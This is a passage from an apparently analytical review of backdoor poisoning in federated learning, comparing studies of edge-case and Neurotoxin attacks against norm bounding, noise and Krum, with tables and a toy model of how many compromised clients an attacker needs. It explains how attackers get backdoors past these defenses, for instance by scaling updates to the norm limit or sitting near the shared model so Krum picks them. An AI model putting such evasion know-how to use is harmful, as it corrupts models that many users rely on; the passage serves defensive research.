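Wang and colleagues gave their attacker a turn in every tenth round and tested five defenses, including norm bounding and weak noise, on three of their tasks. The table shows how much movement their limits allowed, assuming that all clients in a round counted equally:

| Task | Limit | Clients per round | Most movement per attack | Most movement in 100 rounds |
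|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Southwest planes | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| EMNIST, Ardis 7s | 2 | 30 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Tweets about Yorgos Lanthimos | 1.5 | 10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

Model poisoning got past every defense tested, both with and without model replacement. The researchers carefully tuned the attacks to keep their updates short enough to satisfy each defense. The result therefore shows what a well-informed attacker can do, and a less informed one might have less success.

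Data poisoning also got past norm bounding. This is more surprising, because the attacker cannot control the update's length, and training on mislabeled edge cases usually produces a long update. Wang and colleagues suggest that attackers can still insert part of the backdoor each time they take part. Clipping shortens a long update but keeps its direction, so the attacker still gets the largest step the limit allows. In a separate comparison of defenses, norm bounding slowed the backdoor, but an attacker who took part often enough eventually succeeded.

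A server could discard updates that exceed the norm limit instead of shortening (clipping) them. Sun and colleagues treat the two rules as equivalent because they assume that the attacker knows the limit and stays within it. The rules differ for an attacker who can only change the training data, and discarding might have stopped the attack. But it would also exclude some honest clients, since Wang and colleagues found that clients with more data tend to send longer updates.

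The digit task allows a rough comparison with the skeptics' original experiment, by Sun and colleagues. In that experiment, a limit of 3 stopped a backdoor on common 7s with one attacker among 30 clients in every round. That attacker could have moved the model by up to 10 over 100 rounds, about fifteen times as far as the attacker on the Ardis 7s could. Wang and colleagues report that model poisoning can get past all the defenses, and they make no exception for digits. If that holds for the Ardis 7s, the choice of target made up for the much smaller distance the attacker could move the model, although the two teams' models and training also differed.

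### Would a tighter or adaptive limit help?

Wang and colleagues list their norm limits without saying how they chose them, so a better choice might have stopped the attack. Zhang and colleagues chose theirs more systematically in the Neurotoxin experiments. They trained without an attacker under various limits and kept the smallest one that did little harm to accuracy, which was 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for film reviews.

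Backdoors still succeeded under these limits, including backdoors on common inputs. On the Reddit data, even the ordinary attack reached 100% backdoor accuracy on all three sets of phrases with 40 attacked rounds. With one attacker among ten clients, those 40 updates could move the model no further than four full-length updates would without averaging. Because the limit applies to each round separately, a long attack can still move the model far even when the limit is tight. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had 250 consecutive turns in the common-input test, so a limit of 1.0 allowed a total movement of up to 25 after averaging.

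A limit chosen this way has to let honest updates through, so an attacker can always send an update about as long as an honest client's. A lower limit would clip nearly every client's updates, so honest clients would both train and repair the model more slowly. In the formula above, s and f would shrink together, so s/f, the ceiling for an attacker who takes part in every round, would stay roughly the same. Lowering the limit this far works much like lowering the learning rate, which delays the backdoor but doesn't make it less likely to succeed eventually.

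Honest updates generally get shorter as the model converges, so a fixed limit on update length becomes looser relative to them. An adaptive limit addresses this separate weakness. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the clients' learning rate fell by 0.2% per round on all three tasks in the defense test. After 500 rounds it would be 37% of its initial value, while a fixed limit would be unchanged.

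Lycklama and colleagues instead set each round's limit at 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. The median is hard to manipulate as long as most clients are honest. Their limits ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10, and training converged as fast as before. The earlier test's fixed limit of 2 is near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 range, so it wasn't unusually loose for that dataset. On digits, a limit of 2 would be about two to eight times the adaptive one, though update lengths also depend on how clients train.

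Their paper also describes how clients can prove, under secure aggregation, that their updates stay within such limits. Sun and colleagues had left this as an open problem.

### Rare and common targets under the same limit

Lycklama and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether rarity helps an attacker, because they compared rare and common targets under the same adaptive limit. The digit classifier had 3,383 clients, with 30 taking part in each round, and the photograph classifier had 100, with 40 taking part. One client in every round was malicious. The common targets were ordinary 7s and green cars, and the rare ones were European-style 7s and Southwest planes.

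| | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Common target | Below 10% throughout | Below 10% throughout |
| Rare target | 50% after 75 rounds | 50% after 500 rounds |
| Most the attacker could have moved the model by then | 0.6–2.2 | 25–35 |

The last row is the largest possible step times the number of rounds, calculated for the lowest and highest limits the server applied and assuming all clients had equal weight. It is an upper bound on the movement, because honest training presumably undid some of it. The bound is small on digits, as expected from the theorem. It is large on CIFAR-10, so the Southwest backdoor may not be close to the honest model. It may succeed because honest clients seldom correct it.

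In another test, Lycklama and colleagues stamped an artificial pixel pattern on common targets that had resisted the attack, which made them rare. Backdoor accuracy rose by more than 85% on digits and 25% on CIFAR-10, apparently in percentage points. The model learned images of random noise even more easily, memorizing them almost perfectly in under 100 rounds. Both results suggest that the norm bound fails because the target is unusual, regardless of what makes it unusual.

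The attacker also needs less control over the client when the target is rare. Data poisoning then reached at least half the backdoor accuracy of model poisoning, and with random noise as the target the two did about equally well. Norm bounding had already removed most of the advantage of writing an update by hand. Someone who can feed false labels to a phone's ordinary training software may therefore be a serious threat without breaking into the software.

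Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a norm bound can't prevent repeated attacks on rare targets. They argue that such attacks exploit a model's ability to memorize unusual examples, which it needs. For example, an honest client may be the only one with pictures of a certain airline's planes, and its updates look much like those of a malicious client that labels the planes "truck". A bound strict enough to block the malicious client would also keep the model from learning from the honest one.

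This explanation is convincing, but "can't prevent" is a somewhat stronger claim than two image tasks with a malicious client in every round can support. Neither experiment tested an adaptive limit against an attacker who appears only occasionally. Wang and colleagues' attacker appeared every tenth round, but the limits were fixed. Lycklama and colleagues used an adaptive limit, but with an attacker who took part in every round.

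### What durable attacks add

Neurotoxin and Anticipate are designed to make a backdoor last, which doesn't necessarily help it get past a norm bound. Lycklama and colleagues tested both on common targets, along with a simpler attack that keeps training within a fixed distance of the shared model. Under a suitable bound, all three failed, and their backdoor accuracy differed by less than ten percentage points. Larger differences appeared only when the bound was too loose, at 10 for digits and 30 for CIFAR-10.

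This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' success on common phrases, but the attacker's share of each round probably explains much of the difference. That share was 10% in the Neurotoxin experiments, compared with 3.3% on digits and 2.5% on CIFAR-10 in the later study by Lycklama and colleagues. When they raised the share, common-input backdoors began to work there too. On digits, backdoor accuracy was close to zero when up to 6.6% of each round's clients were malicious, but above 50% at 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, it was still low at 5% and passed 50% when half of the clients were malicious.

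One study also used mostly text for its common-input tests, while the other used only images. A norm bound that protects a digit classifier against common-input backdoors may therefore fail on a keyboard model, particularly if the attacker controls a large share of the clients in several consecutive rounds.

### Adding weak noise

Some of the skeptics' evidence combines clipping with random noise. Wang and colleagues found that model poisoning could also get past weak noise. Noise could stop backdoors from data poisoning, but it also reduced the model's accuracy overall and on ordinary planes. Stronger noise reduced accuracy on Southwest planes even more than on other pictures.

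A calculation suggests why the noise has this side effect. The CIFAR-10 model has about 9.2 million weights, and the server added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each. The noise's total length is about 15 (0.005 × √9,200,000), or 75 times the largest step that one attacker could cause. But it is spread over millions of directions, and its typical size along the attacker's direction is only 0.005, a fortieth of that step. That is too weak to cancel the step, so the noise can only disturb the many weights that the backdoor relies on, many of which the main task also uses.

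Noise worked better in Sun and colleagues' digit experiments, but they may have used much more of it. Their text gives 0.025 as the variance, which would make the standard deviation about 0.16, but a figure caption gives 0.025 as the standard deviation. Both standard deviations are well above 0.005, though the same amount of noise can affect two models differently.

Zhang and colleagues tested how weak noise affects a backdoor's lifespan. They used the Reddit phrases about skin color, 40 rounds of attack, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, which didn't reduce ordinary accuracy:

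| | Without noise | With noise | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 17 rounds | 13 rounds | 24% |
| Neurotoxin | 70 rounds | 41 rounds | 41% |

Their explanation is that Neurotoxin uses weights that honest updates disturb less than those an ordinary backdoor uses, so the same noise increases the disturbance by a larger proportion. The lifespans roughly fit this account. If we treat one divided by the lifespan as a rate of fading, noise raised it from 5.9% to 7.7% per round for the ordinary backdoor and from 1.4% to 2.4% for Neurotoxin. The increases are similar in size, but Neurotoxin's is much larger relative to its starting rate.

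Noise reduced Neurotoxin's advantage but didn't remove it. Even with noise, the Neurotoxin backdoor lasted more than twice as long as the ordinary backdoor did without noise. Zhang and colleagues point out that enough noise could keep an attacker from planting the backdoor at all, which would make its durability irrelevant.

### When the attacker never misses a round

The limit gives the least protection when every client takes part in every round. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Hammer and Anvil* with 20 clients training on CIFAR-10. Their attacker is allowed to know the defense and see the honest updates in advance, but to defeat norm bounding it needs to know only the limit, so that the malicious client can scale its update to exactly that length.

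With one malicious client among the 20, the backdoor succeeded 90% of the time with one kind of trigger and 99% with another, averaged over three runs. With two malicious clients, it succeeded more than 99.9% of the time with both kinds of trigger. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was about 88%, higher than in the attacked models with no defense.

Fenaux and colleagues also tried a range of limits with eight malicious clients, and the backdoor eventually succeeded under all of them. Tighter limits delayed it but also reduced the model's accuracy by up to 20%, as we would expect if strict clipping slows honest clients as well as the attacker.

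The triggers were artificial patterns, so these results don't directly show that a backdoor on naturally rare inputs would work as well. But they are consistent with Lycklama and colleagues' finding that a stamped pattern makes a common picture behave like a rare one. For a group of hospitals or banks, the results are strong evidence that norm bounding alone isn't enough, since one dishonest member in 20 could repeat the attack for as long as training lasts. They provide little evidence about phones, most of which will take part at most once.

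### When slowing the attack is enough

The skeptics can accept nearly all of these results and still defend norm bounding for large cross-device systems, because forcing an attacker to spread a backdoor over many rounds is useful if the attacker gets few rounds. Lycklama and colleagues take this view themselves. They think the server will probably pick a given attacker at least once, which makes single-round attacks the most practical kind, and norm bounding stops those. They argue that repeated attacks would require controlling more than 1% of all clients, or hundreds of thousands of devices in a large system.

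The arithmetic gives this reply some support. If each step is limited to 0.2, an attacker who gets four turns during training can move the model by at most 0.8, so a backdoor at distance 1 stays out of reach even if honest clients undo none of that movement. A single phone in a large system would normally get fewer than four turns.

If the attacker gets more turns, however, slowing the attack is enough only if honest training removes enough of each step before the next one. This is least certain for rare inputs. When Lycklama and colleagues planted a digit backdoor in a single round with no limit on the update's norm, the common-input version almost disappeared within a few rounds, while the rare-input version remained for at least 200. Suppose, for illustration, that half of each step remains after 200 rounds. With steps of 0.2, an attack every 100 rounds could move the model by at most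 0.68, too little to reach a backdoor at distance 1. An attack every 50 rounds could move it by up to 1.26, and the backdoor would eventually succeed.

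## How many attackers are needed

Whether norm bounding works depends on how often an attacker participates in training, and the two sides measure this differently. Wang and colleagues say that an edge-case backdoor requires control of only 0.5–1% of users. The weakest attacker in Zhang and colleagues' Neurotoxin tests makes up about 0.2% of the system. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% of clients realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. These figures are not directly comparable, though they look fairly close, because some are shares of clients and others are shares of updates, and they cover different periods.

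### One scale for all the tests

A fairer measure is the attacker's share of updates during the attack. If the server picks clients at random, this share averages M, the compromised share of all clients, however many clients there are. If the attacker takes one of the n places in every g-th round, the share is 1/(gn). For example, an attacker who takes one of ten places in every tenth round sends 1% of updates. To send as many under random selection, the attacker would need to control 1% of all clients.

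The last column of this table gives the number of phones an attacker would need in a system with a billion of them, if the server picked phones at random:

| Test or limit | Malicious share of updates | Phones among a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics' ceiling, model poisoning | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| Skeptics' ceiling, data poisoning | 0.1% | 1 million |
| Edge cases, digits, every tenth round | 0.33% | 3.3 million |
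| Edge cases, CIFAR-10 and tweets, every tenth round | 1% | 10 million |
| Neurotoxin, 100 clients per round | 1% | 10 million |
| Anticipate, randomly chosen rounds | 1–2% | 10–20 million |
| Lycklama and colleagues, rare targets | 2.5–3.3% | 25–33 million |
| SPA | 3% | 30 million |
| Neurotoxin, 10 clients per round | 10% | 100 million |

All of these tests exceed both ceilings.

One older result does fall within the skeptics' range. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 50% backdoor accuracy with eight of 80,000 participants (0.01%). But their attack relied on enlarged updates, which norm bounding shrinks, so the idea that a handful of attackers is enough began as a finding about unprotected systems.

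The ceilings also depend on how many users a product has, so a percentage that is unrealistic for Gboard may be realistic for a smaller app. Zhang and colleagues imagine a company that installs altered firmware on its employees' phones so that a keyboard learns to complete a competitor's name with an accusation of theft. If the company had 100,000 such phones, its share of the keyboard's users would be 0.01% if the keyboard had a billion users, but 1% if it had ten million.

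### Edge-case backdoors at low frequencies

Wang and colleagues tested how the number of attackers affects an edge-case backdoor. In one set of experiments, the attacker took part on a fixed schedule, ranging from every round to once in 100 rounds. In the other, the attacker controlled a fixed pool of 0.5% to 5% of clients and waited for the server to pick them. The backdoor took hold more slowly when the attacker took part less often, but Wang and colleagues report that even a very infrequent attacker gradually succeeds if training goes on long enough.

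They don't name the task in their discussion. If it was CIFAR-10, with 200 clients and ten in each round, the smallest pool of attackers had one client and the largest had ten. The lowest frequency would then be one malicious update in 1,000, or 0.1%, which is the skeptics' upper limit for data poisoning. This would be the best evidence that an edge-case backdoor can work at a share the skeptics consider realistic.

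There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these test results. The description of the tests mentions no defense, and one update can move the model much further without a norm bound than with one. An attacker who appears once in 100 rounds also needs 1,000 rounds to take part ten times and 10,000 rounds to take part a hundred times, while cross-device models typically converge within 500 to 10,000 rounds.

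The learning rate may also have helped the attacker. If it fell steadily, as it did in the defense tests, honest clients repaired the model more slowly as training went on. A backdoor that eventually succeeds under those conditions might fail in a system that keeps learning from new data at a constant rate.

The defense test on digits is a more useful comparison because its malicious share, 0.33%, matches the lower of the two shares in Sun and colleagues' 2019 experiment. At that share, the backdoor on common 7s was less effective than at the higher one, whereas Wang and colleagues report success with rare 7s. Rare inputs therefore seem to reduce the number of attackers needed, but neither group looked for the minimum.

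The small populations also make "one attacker" sound like a weaker requirement than it is. In the CIFAR-10 simulation, the server picks a given client about once every 20 rounds, so a single malicious client takes part about 25 times in 500 rounds, far more often than one phone would in a large system. In a system with a billion phones, an attacker would need to control five million of them to supply the same 0.5% of updates.

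### Forty rounds in a row

The Neurotoxin figure of 0.2% is 40 malicious updates divided by the roughly 22,000 that the server received in the whole simulation. Most of those arrived before the attack began at about round 2,000. While the attack lasted, one update in ten was malicious. If honest clients had trained for twice as long before the attack, the 0.2% figure would have fallen by nearly half, but the attack would have been no harder.

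The same issue arises in the test with 100 clients per round. Zhang and colleagues count 150 malicious updates out of 300,000, or 0.05%. That is below the skeptics' ceiling for data poisoning but five times their ceiling for model poisoning. During the 150 rounds of the attack, however, 1% of updates were malicious.

The paper's appendix confirms that the attacked rounds were consecutive. Random selection would almost never produce such a run with so few attackers. If 0.2% of clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, the chance that it picks at least one malicious client is

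1 − 0.998¹⁰ ≈ 0.0198,

or about 2%. The chance that this happens in each of 40 given rounds is 0.0198⁴⁰, which is about 10⁻⁶⁸. For an even chance of an attacker in all 40 rounds, M would have to be about 33%. In the larger test, with 150 rounds of 100 clients each, it would have to be about 5%.

An attacker doesn't need to take part in consecutive rounds if the backdoor survives the gaps. If 0.2% of clients are malicious and each round uses ten clients, a malicious client is selected about once every 50 rounds. Zhang and colleagues tested only a much shorter gap, with a malicious client in every other round, and even this shortened the backdoors' lifespans. The malicious share in that test was still 5%, 50 times the skeptics' ceiling for data poisoning.

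The same experiments give a rough idea of how long a patient attacker would need. After averaging, the 40 malicious updates amount to at most four full-length ones, and the 150 in the larger test to 1.5. Under random selection, attackers contribute on average the equivalent of M full-length updates per round. If honest training removed none of this, they would need the following number of rounds to match the two experiments:

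| Compromised share (M) | To match 150 updates among 100 clients | To match 40 updates among 10 clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 15,000 rounds | 40,000 rounds |
| 0.1% | 1,500 rounds | 4,000 rounds |
| 1% | 150 rounds | 400 rounds |

Both figures are above the usual 500 to 10,000 rounds at 0.01% and within that range at 0.1%. At 0.1%, though, the attacker would succeed only if honest clients removed very little of the backdoor over thousands of rounds.

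These are estimates for particular phrases on one small language model. Forty rounds was the shortest attack that got the ordinary backdoor to 100% accuracy on all three sets of phrases, so an attacker satisfied with 50% might need fewer. Companies also keep training models after convergence, which gives a patient attacker more time.

### Trading durability for attackers

None of these papers directly shows how durable a backdoor must be to make up for a shortage of attackers. A toy model, which isn't from any of them, can give a rough estimate.

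It extends the earlier ceiling on clipped updates to attackers whom the server picks at random. Let b be how far they have moved the model toward the backdoor, and r the fraction of this distance that honest training leaves in place each round. In the attackers' best case, with a norm limit of τ and K malicious clients among the n in a round,

b_next = r b + τK/n.

With random selection, K is nM on average, so the attackers add τM per round. The number of clients in a round cancels out, because a larger round gives attackers more turns but gives each turn less weight. The distance stops growing on average when the amount that honest training removes, (1 − r)b, equals the amount that the attackers add. The long-run average is therefore

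τM / (1 − r).

The table below gives this average for a norm limit of 2. The half-life is the time honest training takes to remove half the distance if the attackers stop.

| Half-life | M = 0.01% | M = 0.1% | M = 1% | M = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 rounds (r = 0.99) | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 693 rounds (r = 0.999) | 0.2 | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 6,931 rounds (r = 0.9999) | 2 | 20 | 200 | 1,000 |

Suppose again that a working backdoor lies at distance 1. An attacker with 1% of clients reaches it if the half-life is 69 rounds. With 0.01% of clients and the same half-life, the attacker gets only a fiftieth of the way, on average, and would need a half-life of about 6,900 rounds to reach it.

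In this model, making a backdoor ten times as durable has the same long-run effect as recruiting ten times as many phones. Neurotoxin typically doubled a backdoor's lifespan and multiplied it by six in its best case, on Reddit. Lifespan isn't the same as half-life, so the comparison is rough. The added durability helps an attacker, but it doesn't close the hundredfold gap between the 1% attacker share in many experiments and the 0.01% that skeptics allow for model poisoning.

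Combining rare inputs with a durable attack might close the gap. In the Neurotoxin tests, an edge-case backdoor on handwritten digits stayed above 50% for thousands of rounds. If the half-life were similar, the bottom row of the table would apply, and even 0.01% of clients might be enough. The backdoors that used common phrases on Reddit lasted tens to hundreds of rounds, which is closer to the top row. The number of attackers needed could therefore differ a hundredfold between two backdoors, even under the same norm limit.

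Even a durable backdoor needs time to build up. At 0.01%, the attackers add only 0.0002 per round, so they would need 5,000 rounds to reach a distance of 1 even if honest training removed nothing. With a half-life of 6,931 rounds, the average distance is only about 0.1 after 500 rounds and reaches 1 after about 6,900.

Wang and colleagues' claim that an infrequent attacker succeeds if training runs long enough may also need qualifying. In the model, at M = 0.1% with a half-life of 69 rounds, the average levels off at 0.2 however long training continues. For the claim to hold at very low frequencies, honest training must remove almost nothing between attacks, or the attacker must be able to take large steps.

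The average distance can hide short-lived backdoors. With M at 0.01%, r at 0.99 and ten clients per round, the attacker is selected about once in 1,000 rounds. Each selection raises the distance by 0.2, and this increase fades almost completely before the next one. The standard deviation is about 0.045, more than twice the average. With 1,000 clients per round, the attacker is selected more often but adds only 0.002 each time, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.0045. Having fewer clients per round is riskier if a single step is enough for a backdoor, because the company might release the model just after an attack.

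The real relationship is less tidy. Like the earlier formula, the toy model assumes a constant rate of repair, and separate attackers' updates won't point in exactly the same direction. Backdoor accuracy may also rise suddenly at some distance instead of growing in proportion to it. Most importantly, nobody knows the distance to a working backdoor in a production model, so the toy model is useful for comparing attackers but not for estimating how many compromised phones a company can tolerate.

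### A benchmark with random selection

Independent tests can show whether these attacks still work when their designers don't choose the attack schedule. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built for this purpose. In its main tests, the attacker controlled 10% of all clients and could act only when the server happened to pick them. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. The CIFAR-10 simulation had 100 clients, with ten in each round, of which one was malicious on average. The FEMNIST simulation had 3,550 clients, with 30 in each round, of which three were malicious on average.

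The table compares edge-case backdoors with backdoors that use two kinds of artificial trigger. A fixed pattern is the same patch of pixels on every poisoned picture. In a distributed pattern, each attacker trains on only one piece of the patch, and the complete patch later activates the backdoor. The success rates are averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the lifespans use a threshold of 50%.

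| Data and backdoor | Success, plain averaging | Success, norm bounding | Lifespan, plain averaging | Lifespan, norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, edge cases | 46.6% | 46.8% | 0 rounds | 0 rounds |
| CIFAR-10, fixed pattern | 58.2% | 48.9% | 263 | 127 |
| CIFAR-10, distributed pattern | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0 | 0 |
| FEMNIST, edge cases | 91.6% | 93.8% | 198 | 184 |
| FEMNIST, fixed pattern | 65.2% | 66.9% | 48 | 51 |
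| FEMNIST, distributed pattern | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |

Norm bounding made almost no difference to the edge-case backdoor on either data set. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the defense can't stop repeated attacks on rare inputs. On the handwriting data, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time and lasted for most of the 300 rounds after the attack.

The CIFAR-10 result is much less favorable to the attacker. The edge-case backdoor averaged less than 50% even when attackers made up a tenth of all clients, while Wang and colleagues say that 0.5–1% of clients is enough. One possible reason is that Dao and colleagues prepared all attackers' data in the same general way, whereas Wang and colleagues found their attack sensitive to the makeup of that data. A more specialized attacker might have done better, but the result shows that controlling a large share of clients doesn't guarantee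 success.

The server's learning rate, which scales the combined update before the server adds it to the model, may also have limited the backdoor. Dao and colleagues found that a lower rate makes a backdoor slower both to plant and to fade. They set it to 0.1 for every defense that uses such a rate. If that included plain averaging and norm bounding, 300 rounds may have been too few for the backdoor to reach full strength.

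Dao and colleagues conclude that edge-case backdoors generally last longer than fixed patterns. Their FEMNIST figures support this, with lifespans under plain averaging of 198 rounds for edge-case backdoors and 48 for fixed patterns. Their CIFAR-10 figures show the opposite, with 0 rounds for edge-case backdoors and 263 for fixed patterns. The 50% threshold used to measure lifespan partly explains this, since a backdoor that hovers at 47% is given a lifespan of zero even if it never fades.

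The distributed pattern provides the clearest evidence about scheduling. Its original designers had all the attackers take part together at fixed intervals. When the server picked attackers at random instead, the pieces of the pattern no longer reached the model together, and the attack did worse than the fixed pattern on both data sets. When Dao and colleagues restored the original kind of schedule, the attack became stronger and more durable again. So an attack that depends on coordinated turns can lose much of its effect under random selection, even when 10% of clients are malicious.

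### What held up among the durable attacks

Dao and colleagues also tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon on CIFAR-10 with a fixed pattern. The results depended on whether all the malicious clients trained on the same data. When each had its own data, their updates pointed in different directions. With Neurotoxin, each malicious client changed a different set of weights, so together they changed more of the weights that honest clients also use. Honest training could then erase the backdoor more easily.

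This matters because when phones are selected at random from a large population, each turn usually goes to a different phone. An attacker who poisons the data on many phones may be unable to make their data match, but one who controls the phones' software could give them all the same data, so the condition is less of an obstacle to model poisoning. Dao and colleagues justified using different data by saying that the attacker controls these clients, but an attacker with that control could just as well give them the same data.

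They also report that the Neurotoxin experiments trained and tested the backdoor on the same data. If so, its published accuracy partly measures how well the model memorized the attacker's examples, and a backdoor might fail on new inputs of the same kind before the end of its published lifespan. That would be a serious problem for a backdoor meant to work on unfamiliar photographs, but less so for one triggered by a short phrase that users type word for word.

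The most successful attacks in the benchmark used triggers adjusted to fool the model. One of them, IBA, reached a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 50% until the end of the test, with or without norm bounding. But its trigger already worked up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned anything. This supports the suspicion that such attacks partly exploit an existing weakness in the model, as adversarial examples do. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how many attackers it takes to plant a backdoor on natural inputs.

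Norm bounding worked very well against attackers who could act in only one round. With a fixed pattern and enlarged updates, the attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 99.4% of the time under plain averaging and 0% under norm bounding. On handwritten characters, the rates were 87.6% and 0.5%. All the malicious clients took part in that round, so norm bounding worked even against a large coordinated group.

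The language tests had much larger populations. About 83,000 Reddit users trained a next-word model, with 100 taking part in each round, and about 660,000 Twitter users trained a sentiment classifier, with 50 in each round. The attackers enlarged their updates for 200 rounds, and Dao and colleagues mention no defense for these tests. Backdoor success stayed above 95% during the attack and for the 200 rounds afterward. But the large populations don't make these tests realistic, because the attackers again controlled 10% of clients, which would be about 66,000 accounts in the Twitter simulation.

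Dao and colleagues fix the share of attackers at 10%, which is 100 times the skeptics' ceiling for data poisoning and 1,000 times their ceiling for model poisoning. They call this a small fraction, but list as a limitation that a fixed 10% may not reflect real deployments. Their benchmark improves on most earlier tests in how the server selects attackers, but it doesn't show whether a realistic number of attackers would succeed.

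### A benchmark where nobody waits for a turn

A second benchmark, *SoK*, was published in 2025 by Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Neurotoxin. In its simulations, every client takes part in every round, rather than a random selection, so attackers are present in every round. These conditions are closer to federated learning among a small group of organizations than to training a phone keyboard.

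The benchmark compares 15 attacks under plain averaging and 17 defenses. The success rates below are averages over all of these, for training in which clients take several steps before reporting back, as in federated averaging. The fixed pattern, which the paper calls BadNets, is again a patch of pixels.

| Data | How clients' data compare | Edge cases | Neurotoxin | Fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
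| MNIST digits | Similar | 57.5% | 74.6% | 63.0% |
| MNIST digits | Uneven | 78.9% | 69.7% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 33.9% | 17.2% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uneven | 34.7% | 38.5% | 78.8% |

As in BackFed, edge-case backdoors did much better on handwriting than on CIFAR-10, and so did Neurotoxin. The simple fixed pattern beat both attacks in every row except the first. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern's success partly to its simplicity, since attacks with more adjustable settings adapt less well to new data and training methods. They still rank edge-case backdoors, but not Neurotoxin, among the most powerful data-poisoning attacks overall.

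The comparison is somewhat unfair to Neurotoxin, which is designed to keep a backdoor working after the attacker leaves. Here the attacker never leaves and can repair the backdoor in every round. The averages also combine results against weak and very strong defenses, so a rate of 35% could mean that a backdoor works moderately well against all of them or very well against a few.

In the same digit tests, averaged over the same defenses, the edge-case attack also reduced ordinary accuracy by about ten points, from 98.5% to 87.7% when clients had similar data and from 91.4% to 81.0% when their data were uneven. A company would probably notice such a drop, which would defeat the purpose of a backdoor. The attack's success rate alone therefore makes it look more dangerous than it was in these tests.

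Norm bounding gave almost no protection when everyone took part in every round. On MNIST, the average success of the seven data-poisoning attacks was 76.7% under plain averaging and 75.6% under norm bounding. These averages cover both versions of training and include attacks that don't use rare inputs. The result fits the earlier evidence that limiting the size of each update can't stop an attacker who can keep sending updates.

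The distributed pattern again shows how much participation matters. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 63.3% of the time in this benchmark, averaged over many defenses, but only 37.8% of the time with no defense in BackFed, where the server picked attackers at random. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so selection may not explain the whole gap, but the direction of the gap matches BackFed's own scheduling test.

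### When one attacker is already a large share

The skeptics' percentages mostly do not apply when the clients are organizations. One dishonest member makes up 5% of the clients in a group of 20 and 1% in a group of 100. Since these groups rarely have more than about a hundred members, a single attacker nearly always has at least ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for data poisoning on phones. The attacker also takes part in every round, so the schedules that look unrealistic for phones are normal here.

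A dishonest hospital can have still more influence under federated averaging, which weights clients by how much data they have, because it might claim more records than it holds. Dao and colleagues gave all clients equal weight in their benchmark to rule this out. A real group could do the same, but a small clinic would then have as much influence as a large hospital.

Suppose the toy model has equal weights, a norm limit of 2 and a half-life of 69 rounds. One attacker in a group of 20 would then reach a backdoor at distance 1 in 11 rounds, while one in a group of 100 would need about 69 rounds.

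## What stronger defenses can do and whom they exclude

An attacker who takes part often enough can get a backdoor on rare inputs past norm bounding. Stronger defenses compare the updates with one another, repair the model afterward, or add enough noise to guarantee that a few clients can't change the model much. These defenses reduce accuracy, take more computing time or weaken privacy, and some also exclude honest people with unusual data.

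### Keeping the updates that agree

Krum, a rule from 2017, is based on the assumption that honest updates lie close together and malicious ones lie apart. As Fenaux and colleagues describe it, the server scores each update by adding up its distances to its n − a − 2 nearest neighbors, where n is the number of clients in the round and a is the number assumed to be malicious. The server then applies only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum instead averages several low-scoring updates, n − a of them in Wang and colleagues' tests.

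Take seven clients, a model with a single weight, and a server that assumes one attacker. Each score then counts the four nearest neighbors:

| Client | Update | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary data | +0.10 | 0.12 |
| B, ordinary data | +0.11 | 0.09 |
| C, ordinary data | +0.12 | 0.08 |
| D, ordinary data | +0.14 | 0.10 |
| E, ordinary data | +0.15 | 0.13 |
| F, honest but with rare data | +0.60 | 1.88 |
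| G, malicious | −0.30 | 1.67 |

Krum applies C's update. Multi-Krum drops F, the client with the highest score, and keeps the attacker. These numbers are invented to produce that outcome, and with slightly different ones Multi-Krum would drop G. But the score measures only how far a client's update is from the others, so it can't distinguish a client teaching the model something false from one teaching it something new.

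Krum and Multi-Krum did stop some attacks that norm bounding had let through. On CIFAR-10, both blocked data poisoning with mislabeled Southwest planes, because it produces long updates that lie far from the others. On the tweets about Yorgos Lanthimos, Krum blocked data poisoning but Multi-Krum did not. Wang and colleagues list these failures as a weakness of their attack and suggest that a better-disguised data set might overcome it.

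Krum made model poisoning more effective. An attacker who keeps the malicious update close to the shared model can get Krum to pick it. No honest updates then dilute it, so the attacker achieves model replacement without enlarging the update. Fenaux and colleagues found the same weakness with an attacker who sees the honest updates in advance and sends a compromise between them and the backdoored update. With one such attacker among 20 clients, backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 97% under Krum.

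### Honest clients who resemble attackers

Wang and colleagues tested whether these rules exclude honest people. They divided the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest clients, who labeled them correctly, and recorded whose updates each rule accepted. Krum never picked any of the ten. They made up 5% of the 200 clients, so a rule that chose clients at random would have picked one of them about once in 20 rounds. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted them, but only when several were in the same round and so had each other as neighbors.

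In a second test, the researchers divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients, all of whom took part in every round, and gave one honest client 588 extra pictures of WOW Airlines planes, correctly labeled "airplane". An attacker with mislabeled pictures of Southwest planes took part for 50 rounds. Krum rejected both the attacker and the client with the WOW planes, and the finished model did poorly on the WOW pictures. Without a defense, the model learned both the WOW planes and the backdoor.

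To express this as a number, Wang and colleagues use the accuracy-parity ratio,

p_min / p_max,

where p_min is the model's accuracy on the data of the client it serves worst, and p_max its accuracy on the data of the client it serves best. The ratio is 1 if the model serves everyone equally well and 0 if it gets everything wrong for someone. It was lower with Krum than with no defense.

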